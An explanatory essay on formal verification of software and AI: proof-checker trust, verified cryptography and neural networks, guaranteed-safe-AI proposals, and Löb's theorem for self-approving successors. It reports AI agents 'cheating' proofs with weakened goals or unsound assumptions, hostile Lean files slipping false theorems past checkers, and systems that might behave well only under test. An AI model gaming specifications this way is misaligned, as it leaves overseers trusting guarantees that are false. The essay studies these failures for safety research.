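*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a more recent article on the site kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs. The tests uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof had assumed that this code was correct.

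Some properties are unproved because the model cannot express them. SymCrypt's developers wrote the code so that its running time should not depend on secret keys, but Ho and colleagues' model does not represent time, so their theorems do not cover this property. SymCrypt relies instead on separate tests of the compiled code.

### Specifications that prove too little

Suppose the specification of a sorting program is

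∀l. Sorted(sort(l))

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, since an empty list is sorted. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI agent that must produce both a specification and a proof can omit such a requirement by mistake, or deliberately, because weaker statements are easier to prove. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to "cheat" with weakened goals or unsound assumptions, so people have to review every important theorem statement.

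*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) reports a subtler mistake. In its protocol, two people, Alice and Bob, have to end up with a shared secret key. An AI-written version computed the key from Alice's and Bob's data combined, although neither had access to both. Lean accepted the definition because it was valid mathematics, but nobody could have carried out that version of the protocol.

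People make such mistakes too. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), libcrux's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard method of exchanging keys, defined a different function from the one in the standard. The error had been there since the first version in August 2024. The project had also set its tool to accept the relevant proof without checking it, even though a status file listed that part as verified. If the code itself follows the standard, an attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the error.

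There are several ways to test a specification. Ho and colleagues translate each standard into Lean line by line, run the definitions on the official test data, and prove expected properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Google DeepMind put two old bugs back into test versions of the Signal program. Machine-checked proofs then showed that each version violated a security theorem, so the theorems were at least strong enough to exclude those bugs. Another precaution is to prevent the agent from changing the specification. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent had to prove an existing library correct again without changing the conditions that people had written for its functions. It succeeded with less proof code than the people had used, and a comparison of all 118 source files confirmed that the conditions were unchanged.

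Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which Claude formalised a piece of software and produced 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not show that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck is now choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the examples above support their view.

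Keles wants people to say which properties of which program they have proved, instead of calling software "formally verified". He thinks the old phrase was tolerable while proofs were rare, because other researchers reviewed each one closely and built further systems on it. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of verified software by perhaps a thousand, far more than anyone can review that closely. He suggests that each project list what it trusts and what it proves, and this is starting to become normal. For Signal, the trusted part is about 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor model, which is a small fraction of the whole but still a lot to read. The Ethereum Foundation has audited a Lean verification of SP1, a virtual machine, by going through the code and listing what it assumes and what it proves. The developers' announcement had disclosed some unusual assumptions,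 including that the machine's memory behaves consistently.

### Trusting the proof checker

LCF's protected theorem type limits how much of a proof assistant people need to trust. The HOL systems use it so that only their kernels can create theorems. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, short enough for one person to read. However, the protection is only as strong as the programming language. HOL Light is written in OCaml, which has a function called Obj.magic that lets a value of any type be treated as a value of any other. A user determined to cheat can use it to create a theorem without proving it.

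The second design, used by Lean and Rocq, stores the proof so that a separate program can check it again later. That checker can run on another computer, and somebody else can write it in another language. Two unrelated programs would then both have to accept a false theorem for the error to go unnoticed. This design needs the storage that Milner wanted to avoid in the 1970s, and proofs of several million lines need a lot of it.

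A second check matters more when an AI system wrote the proof. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a service for checking Lean proofs in bulk, warns that a Lean file can compile without proving the intended statement. The file may add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or redefine a notation so that the theorem only looks like the right one. AXLE's checker rejects all axioms except three standard ones. But it relies on the kernel having checked everything in the file, so it can miss a false theorem that a hostile file inserts directly into Lean's memory. Slower tools, such as lean4checker and Comparator, guard against this by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel.

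Running the same kernel twice does not reveal a mistake in the kernel, and kernels do have mistakes. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. Rocq's kernel is much larger than HOL Light's because its type theory is richer. Keles notes that when somebody announces a new Lean proof, people now ask whether a language model could have exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

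Some proofs also bypass the kernel for speed. The SymCrypt proofs use a Lean command called native_decide, which compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the answer. They therefore depend on Lean's compiler and runtime as well, and the buffer overflow found in the zlib experiment was in that runtime. One way to reduce this kind of dependence is to verify the checker too, as was done for Candle, a version of HOL Light built with CakeML.

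## Can an AI system that has learned its behaviour be specified and verified?

In a compiler or an operating system, each line of code has a purpose that its author can explain. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network does well on examples, and usually nobody can tell what a particular weight is for.

We can try to verify the training program, the trained network, or the finished system's effects on the world. A proof about one does not carry over to the others. A correct training program can produce a bad network, and a network with a proved property can still do harm if the property leaves out something important.

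### The training program

A training program calculates a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. It then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with each weight. It uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Mistakes in the gradient are hard to notice because training may still partly work, and poor results have many other possible causes, such as noisy data.

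Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved it correct there. They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer enters 1/(1 + eˣ) as its derivative. When the programmer tries to prove this correct, Lean simplifies the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

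The two sides differ for every x except 0, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is the true derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the bug.

Certigrad trains models that make random choices as they compute. The loss is then an average over those choices, and the program estimates its gradient by sampling. The main theorem is that the estimate is correct on average:

∀g ∀θ. E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)]

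Here g is any model that the system can represent, θ is its weights, X is the random values that arise in it, and bprop is the gradient that the program calculates. On the right, ∇ is the true gradient with respect to θ. The theorem requires, among other things, that the relevant functions are differentiable. Higher-order logic suits the theorem because averages and gradients are operations on functions.

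The proof exposed two bugs in a faster version of the program. It relies on properties of real numbers and integrals that Selsam and colleagues assumed as axioms, and they warn that a single careless axiom can invalidate the whole proof. For example, the harmless-looking axiom "x/x = 1 for every x" implies that 0 equals 1, because 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Certigrad trained a small network that uses two layers to compress images of handwritten digits and two to reconstruct them. The network learned as well as it did in TensorFlow, a standard training system, but each pass through the data took 7% longer. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program rounds its numbers and relies on an unverified library to multiply matrices.

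In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for a wider range of networks, without the random choices. They also defined rounded arithmetic in Lean at the level of individual bits, so users can prove results about rounding errors. The proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors.

Neither theorem restricts what a trained network will do. The gradient can be correct while the loss rewards the wrong behaviour.

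### A network small enough to read

Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, import trained networks into Isabelle/HOL and prove theorems about them. One network classifies 2 × 2 pixel images as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The network has 4 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 3 outputs.

This network is so small that Isabelle can reduce it to a short formula. Let a and b be the pixels on one side of the image, and c and d the pixels opposite them. The network computes

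s = a + 2b + 4c + 8d

If s is between 2.5 and 3.5 or between 11.5 and 12.5, the network outputs a line in the direction of a and b. If s is between 4.5 and 5.5 or between 9.5 and 10.5, it outputs a line in the other direction. Otherwise it outputs no line. In effect, the network converts the image to a binary number and tests whether it is 3, 12, 5 or 10.

Brucker and Stell prove that the network gives exactly one answer for every image and tolerates a little noise. For example, if a and b are at least 0.96 and c and d are at most 0.04, it always detects the line through a and b, because the formula then gives an s of at most 3 + 12 × 0.04 = 3.48. If a and b are fully black but c and d are 0.05, s is 3.6 and the network doesn't detect the line.

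The formula also shows a mistake that these theorems don't cover. A pale grey image with 0.2 in every pixel gives s = 3, so the network reports a line.

Brucker and Stell prove that a second network, with 9 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, classifies four particular images correctly. Larger networks do not reduce to readable formulas. According to *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025), the largest network anyone had verified purely in a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. Automatic verifiers built for neural networks had handled up to millions of neurons.

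### How automatic verifiers work

These verifiers mostly prove properties such as the local robustness of an image classifier. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. Suppose the input x is between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x + 1, another computes x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 1, but the two neurons have the ranges 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the method concludes only that the output is between 0 and 2. A better method keeps the formulas x + 1 and x, subtracts them, and gets 1.

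An exact answer may require splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise give 0. Once we fix which neurons have positive inputs, the network is a linear function, and ordinary methods for linear constraints can settle the question. However, 300 such neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers use ranges to rule out most cases without examining them.

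George and colleagues tested how much of this work Lean can check, using 30 robustness questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their Lean program confirmed robustness in none of them with ranges alone and in 6 with linear formulas. An outside verifier with a stronger method confirmed 13. The Lean program ran on the processor's ordinary rounded arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so its 6 confirmations are weaker than theorems the kernel has checked.

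A much simpler classifier, with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden neurons, did better. It labels 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the Lean checker confirmed for 318 images that no change of up to 0.02 per pixel alters the answer.

A verifier may also analyse a slightly different network from the one in use. Developers usually export a network from one program to another before verifying it, and the two programs may handle details such as the edges of an image differently. Rounding errors can also make a verifier's result wrong. George and colleagues cite work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who used these errors to find counterexamples to robustness claims that verifiers had accepted. The standard format for stating such properties now has a formal definition, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) checks for consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

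### Keeping a car on the road

Robustness concerns one input at a time, but a machine's safety depends on a long series of decisions. Daggitt and colleagues combine an automatic verifier with a proof assistant to cover both. In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind, using the current and previous readings of a sensor that measures the car's distance from the middle of the road. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25.

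The proof requires just one property of the network. If x is the current reading, y the previous one, and c(x, y) the change in sideways velocity that the network orders, then

Spec(c) means ∀x ∀y. (|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25) → |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

In other words, the network has to stay close to the simple rule "order y − 2x". To see why this is enough, let p be the car's previous position and q its current one. If the network ordered no change and the wind stayed the same, the car would move by q − p again and arrive at 2q − p. The order adds y − 2x, give or take 1.25, and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. Since x is q plus a sensor error and y is p plus a sensor error, the positions cancel:

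(2q − p) + (y − 2x) = (previous error) − 2 × (current error)

This is at most 0.75 in size. The car's next distance from the middle is therefore less than 0.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, where the road ends. The next sensor reading is below 3.25, so the same argument applies, by induction, at every step.

The complete proof has two parts, where N is the actual network and Car(f) is the car with f as its controller:

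(∀f. Spec(f) → Safe(Car(f))) ∧ Spec(N)

The first part quantifies over functions, like the earlier theorem about guards, and people prove it in a proof assistant without looking at the network. The second part is a first-order statement about one network, here with two inputs and three layers, and the automatic verifier Marabou proves it by showing that no counterexample exists. The Vehicle language lets people write Spec once, in metres, and its compiler translates Spec for the proof assistant, Marabou and the training program. Networks often fail to learn such a property from examples alone, so for training the compiler turns Spec into a loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying it.

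Vehicle's language can express properties that the verifier Marabou cannot prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that Vehicle's language is higher-order, while that of its rival CAISAR is first-order. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and cannot handle "for all" combined with "there exists", so Vehicle rejects specifications that need nonlinear constraints or that combination.

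*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) repeats the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. It also uses Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device with a neural controller, described by differential equations instead of separate time steps. These proofs cover all future times, whereas fully automatic tools that analyse a network together with its surroundings usually guarantee safety only for a limited time.

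The proof assistant has to accept Vehicle's report that Marabou succeeded, because Vehicle does not yet produce a proof that the kernel could check. Vehicle does store a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if somebody retrains the network. Vehicle also treats weights as exact real numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example and say their method does not easily apply to language or vision, where nobody has a clear criterion of correctness.

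Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry suggested a partial solution to this problem in their work on "verified AI", which is to specify the behaviour of the whole car. Engineers can require that the car keep a minimum distance from every object on the road, then work out from that requirement what the vision network has to get right. Someone still has to model how the objects produce the images that the network receives.

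### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to AI systems in general. Seshia and Omohundro are among the authors. They want three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

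"Safety" here has its everyday meaning. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation never happens, or an upper limit on its probability. One version of it is

∀M. Plausible(M) → P(the system violates the specification in M) ≤ ε

where M is a world model. A world model is a function that takes a situation and an action and returns the probabilities of what happens next, so this formula is higher-order too.

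Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a long series of successful tests shows little about very rare failures. To give 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million miles, a self-driving car has to drive about three million miles without a failure, and the result may no longer hold if other drivers change their behaviour. A system might also detect tests and behave well only in them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

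The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, announced a £59 million programme in 2024, called Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, call proof the only path to controllable general AI. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the hardware's rules. For example, a DNA synthesiser would make nothing without a proof of safety. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, and people would keep control of the specifications. Even a hostile AI system could supply a proof, since checking it takes little computation and its validity does not depend on who wrote it. People would need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the AI system.

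This division of labour already works for ordinary software. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and the proofs to be the two hard steps. AI agents have since done both for cryptographic libraries, while people reviewed the specifications. But understanding a specification can take a lot of work, as the Signal proofs show. For a machine that acts on the physical world, people also have to understand the world model. A proof about a DNA synthesiser depends on a model of what each molecule could do in a human body, and nobody has a complete one.

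Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. When an AI system writes a verified library, nobody has to verify the AI system. The approach is much less promising for holding a conversation or recognising a pedestrian, since people turned to neural networks for these tasks because they did not know how to write ordinary programs for them.

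### Harm has no agreed formula

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally. One common proposal is that an action harms somebody if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been:

Harm(π, i) means Welfare(i, π) < Welfare(i, π₀)

Here π is what the system does, π₀ is what it would have done by default, and i is a person. This comparison of policies is easy to express in higher-order logic, but expressing it that way doesn't help us choose π₀. Suppose an AI system has one ambulance and two patients, and sends the ambulance to the first patient. The system has not harmed the second patient if the default is to send nobody, but it has if the default is to send the ambulance to whoever called first and the second patient called first.

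Dalrymple and colleagues reply that in a particular setting one can often replace "harm" with something measurable, such as a dose of radiation. They say that where people disagree about the definition, one can require the system to satisfy several specifications at once, and that society as a whole should decide which risks are acceptable. They also suggest learning specifications from data. This seems weaker, because a learned specification can be wrong in the same ways as a learned policy, and a proof would then show only that the system meets the wrong specification.

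Before adopting a definition, people can use an expressive logic to derive its consequences and look for contradictions, as Benzmüller and colleagues did with rules about personal data. Choosing between consistent definitions is still a moral and political decision.

### World models leave things out

The car theorem covers every possible sequence of winds that changes by at most 1 per step, so nobody has to predict which one will occur. But the model does not include punctures, so the theorem does not apply to a car with a flat tyre.

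Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, it should be conservative, like the model of the tank whose inflow could be 0 or 1. They also accept distributions over many models. Quantifying over functions lets a single theorem cover every model in a class but, as with the tank, a larger class leaves fewer safe actions. If the wind could change by 2 per step, the car proof would fail even for a network that followed the rule y − 2x to within 1.25.

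No logic can show that the real world belongs to the class of models a proof covers. Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million in every plausible model, but there is a 1% chance that the real world is unlike all of them. The overall limit is then just over 1%. A better proof would hardly lower it, because most of the risk comes from the chance that the models are wrong, so further work on the models would help more.

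Tegmark and Omohundro mention, as evidence of poor security, that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that the missiles launch only when somebody enters the right code would not have helped unless the model also covered how people choose codes.

For this reason, guaranteed safety looks most realistic for systems such as the medical device, which have a narrow job in surroundings that engineers already model well. A general assistant that talks to millions of people affects the world through their decisions, and under a conservative model of those decisions it would be able to say very little.

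### Verification is undecidable in general

David Jilk argued in 2016 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent meets a given standard of behaviour. This is close to Rice's theorem, and Roman Yampolskiy has used similar results to argue that advanced AI cannot be fully verified. The mathematics is right, but like Rice's theorem it does not rule out a proof about one particular agent. If developers can't find such a proof, they can change the agent's design or not deploy it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the hardware would not run a safe program that came without a proof, which wastes a useful program but does no harm.

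Unlike an arbitrary program, a fixed network of the kind Marabou handles always finishes after the same number of steps. An algorithm can decide any linear property of its inputs and outputs, although the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verification becomes undecidable when the network is part of an agent that writes and runs programs with no time limit, because the agent's behaviour may then depend on whether some program halts.

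Higher-order logic extends what people can prove, but it still has limits. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and stopping if it finds one, will run for ever. Second-order arithmetic can prove this, but it has the same limit when the program searches for contradictions in second-order arithmetic. The safety of a practical machine is unlikely to depend on such a statement, but these statements become relevant when a system reasons about its own proofs.

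Yampolskiy also points out that whatever verifies a system needs verifying too, and so does whatever verifies that. Small kernels and independent checkers greatly reduce how much must be taken on trust, but they do not eliminate it. Jilk also argues that proofs cannot guarantee outcomes in the physical world. This is the problem of world models again, and I think it is the more serious of his points.

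### A limit from complexity?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of around a million. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) if the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound formal system whose proofs a computer can list, and any large enough n, the system proves no statement of the form

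P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

If there were a proof that K(x) > n for some x, we could write a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one of this form, and then prints x. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to contain n, which takes about log n digits. So a program much shorter than n prints x, which contradicts K(x) > n.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. Gregory Chaitin had already shown that a formal system cannot prove that a string x has Kolmogorov complexity K(x) > n for large n. It therefore cannot prove the combined statement that x complies with the policy, P(x), and that K(x) > n, whatever the policy is. A verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the policy is that the output must be an exact copy of the input, and the input is a million coin tosses. Comparing the two strings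 digit by digit proves that the output complies, even though the formal system cannot prove that the string is complex.

The conclusion still holds for some policies. If the policy is "the program in the output never halts", every sound formal system fails to prove compliance in infinitely many compliant cases. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, so some of these cases have a complexity above it. But the cause is undecidability, which Gödel and Turing had already established, and a more expressive logic does not remove it.

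Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each action, for others to check. This is a sensible design, close to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose. It also counts against the claimed limit, because a fixed checker that can accept a proof for every compliant action is the kind of verifier that the conclusion rules out.

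## Why can a system not simply trust its successor's proofs?

An AI system that attaches a proof to each action may propose replacing itself with a new version. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) treats verifying systems that modify themselves, possibly many times in a row, as a separate research problem. One of Gödel's theorems makes it difficult to prove such a change safe in the obvious way.

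### Approving a replacement

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a design with three parts. A fallback policy fb gives a default action for each observation o, such as doing nothing. A suggester, which may be very capable and which nobody has to trust, proposes an action a with a formal proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

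where EU is expected utility. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the system performs a, and otherwise it performs fb(o). This is the guard from the tank example with a proof checker as its check. Whatever the suggester proposes, the system does at least as well as its fallback, provided that T, the formal system in which the proofs are written, proves only true inequalities.

Now let the proposed action be "replace me with this new version", where the new version has the same design, its own fallback policy fb′, and a verifier that also accepts proofs in T. The old verifier needs a proof that the replacement is at least as good as the old fallback. Such a proof has two parts:

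- The new version's fallback actions would do at least as well as the old fallback.
- In every situation o, the action new(o) that the new version takes is at least as good as fb′(o).

The claim about fallbacks is an ordinary claim about the world. For the claim about new(o), the old version can read the new version's code and prove that, for every o, either new(o) is fb′(o) or the new verifier has accepted a proof that new(o) is at least as good. If new(o) is fb′(o), there is nothing left to show. Otherwise the old version has to get from "T proves the inequality" to "the inequality is true". If Prov(P) means that T proves P, this step has the form

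Prov(P) → P

which is a reflection principle.

The old version can't avoid this step by checking the successor's proofs itself. Given a particular proof of P in T, it could go through the steps and derive P too, but it has to approve the successor before the proofs exist and before anyone knows which actions the successor will propose. Similarly, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect moves that tended to win. According to *Vingean reflection*, the corresponding rule in logic is to mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every o".

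In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the tiling-agents problem. The problem is to find a design that keeps approving successors of the same design, the way a tile repeats across a floor.

Some guards, such as the tank's, do not have this problem. The tank's guard checks only simple arithmetic, and T easily proves that any action passing this check keeps the level safe. A system could therefore approve a successor that has a new neural network behind the same guard. The problem arises when the guard checks whether there is a proof in T, because T then has to prove something about its own proofs.

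### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. This matters for successors because an inconsistent system proves everything, so it could prove any action "safe", as the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* explains.

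Martin Löb proved a sharper result in 1955. If T proves Prov(P) → P for some sentence P, then T proves P. So T can prove the reflection principle only for sentences that it proves anyway. The argument needs three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- (b) T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- (c) T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

It also needs Gödel's method of self-reference, which gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → P). In words, L is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose T proves Prov(P) → P.

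1. T proves L → (Prov(L) → P), by the choice of L. By (a) and (b), T also proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(P)).
2. By (c), Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)), so T proves Prov(L) → Prov(P).
3. Together with the assumption, this means that T proves Prov(L) → P.
4. But L is equivalent to Prov(L) → P, so T proves L. By (a), T proves Prov(L), and by step 3 it proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

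If a system's axioms include the reflection principle for that same system, for every P, then by Löb's theorem the system proves every P. It proves that filling a full tank is safe, and a verifier that relies on it will accept anything. Fallenstein and Soares note that it also proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new version's fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

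### Richer logics and shorter proofs

Moving from first-order to higher-order logic does not remove the obstacle. The proof above uses self-reference and facts (a) to (c), and does not depend on what T's quantifiers range over. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the same conditions produce the theorem in other logics, with "the agent believes P" in place of Prov(P). In the usual logic of belief, an agent's beliefs are consistent and the agent believes that they are. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, it believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid this.

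HOL includes arithmetic and a computer can check its proofs, so it meets the conditions. The standard semantics doesn't change this, because it fixes what HOL's formulas mean and Prov concerns only which formulas the rules derive.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. For example, HOL with an extra axiom that postulates a large enough set can prove that HOL without that axiom is consistent.

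Limiting the length of proofs helps only in principle. If the successor may use only proofs of up to k symbols, T can establish that all of them are right about P by checking each one, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with k. A shorter argument would be subject to a bounded version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch. Roughly, if T can prove in general that a short proof of P would make P true, then P has a short proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this to a program that cooperates only if it finds a short proof that the other player will cooperate. When two copies of the program meet, both find such a proof, provided the length limit is large enough. How large the limit must be is an open question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists among its open problems how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of Prov(P)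 → P.

### Keeping the checker fixed

One way to avoid this problem is never to replace the verifier. People outside the system establish once that whatever the verifier accepts is true, so the system never has to prove that T is sound. It can then replace its suggester any number of times without proving anything about the new one, because the design works for every suggester, just as the guard theorem holds for every controller.

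*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which can change its own rules while running. Each change must come with a Lean proof that it only adds to what the interpreter could already do. For example, the expression (2 3 4) puts the number 2 where a function should be. A gate accepts a change that makes this expression mean 2 × 3 × 4, which gives 24, and leaves (+ 1 2) equal to 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because the required proof does not exist. The system can also change the gate's criteria, but only if another gate one level up approves. Lean's kernel checks the proofs at every level.

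A system with a fixed verifier cannot give it new axioms or a faster algorithm, however good the reasons. The verifier also checks only actions that pass through it, so the original problem returns if the system builds a separate machine with a different verifier. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling agents, a reader argues for accepting a fixed "meta level" of this kind, since the rest of the system could still become very powerful. This seems the best choice for systems that people can build now, because proof checkers rarely need to change and people can examine each change themselves.

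### Descending trust

If the verifier has to change, each version can use a slightly weaker system than the one before. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. A version that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ has the axioms

Prov₆(P) → P

where Prov₆ means provability in T₆. Löb's theorem does not apply, because T₇ makes no such claim about T₇. The successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements the system is down to T₀ and can't approve any more in this way.

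Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, give the example of a chain that starts at T₁₀₀, which only postpones the end. Starting at an infinite ordinal does not help either, because each successor needs a smaller ordinal and a descending sequence of ordinals always ends, a fact that ACL2's termination proofs also rely on. Each successor also reasons with fewer axioms than its predecessor, even though it is meant to be an improvement.

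Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems S₀, S₁, S₂, ... in which each system proves only true statements and has a restricted reflection principle for the next. The principle covers only sentences P of the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where a computer can decide each ψ(n). One example is "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps". Such sentences express safety properties in the technical sense, because any violation shows up in finite time. A system can therefore approve successors indefinitely if the approval relies only on proofs of sentences of this form.

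Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can also take this form. Suppose each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, later steps count for less, and a computer can calculate all the numbers exactly. Each expected utility is then an infinite sum. Sum A is at least as large as sum B exactly when, for all m and n, the total of A's first m terms plus the most that its remaining terms could add is at least the total of B's first n terms. A computer can check this for any given m and n. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

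### The procrastination paradox

The restriction to safety properties excludes goals such as "the button eventually gets pressed". Suppose a system's goal is for the button to get pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, an identical version faces the same choice at the next step. If each version trusts the next one's proofs, the system can reason that the next version will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the system concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

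Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. If the system instead uses ordinary set theory, with "press the button" as its fallback, it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing it, so the verifier rejects the proposal to wait and the system presses the button. The obstacle from Löb's theorem blocks some bad replacements as well as good ones, and any scheme that removes it must ensure in some other way that the button gets pressed.

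Fallenstein's sequence passes this test, because a system that waits for ever has proved something false, that the button will get pressed, and no system in the sequence proves anything false. People can also restate the goal with a deadline. "The button gets pressed within ten steps" is a safety property, and at the tenth step there is no later version to leave the task to.

### The Gödel machine

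Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a machine that rewrites itself on the strength of proofs. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the machine runs a program for its current task alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, its utility function u, and whatever its designers know about the environment. It may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, as soon as it has proved a target theorem of the form

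u(switch to the new program now) > u(carry on with the present program)

(A relaxed version requires only ≥.) Carrying on includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so if the theorem is true, switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the present searcher might find. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

In one example, the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, but the machine could get the maximum reward just by pressing a lever over and over. Suitable axioms allow a short proof that it should stop the set-up and start pressing. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will miss any improvement whose value it can't prove, but says people could not do much about such cases either.

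Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. To approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it would have to trust proofs from those axioms, which Löb's theorem prevents. It also has trouble showing that a rewrite is better than carrying on, because it would need an upper limit on how well the present program could do. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the present program could "prove" any rewrite to be an improvement, and by luck it might adopt the best one. Since the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that some other rewrite is strictly better.

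The lever example avoids both difficulties because the new program does not rely on proofs, and no program could earn more than the maximum by luck. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Proving this looks harder, because finding proofs faster helps only if the proofs lead to good rewrites.

### Improvements that a gate misses

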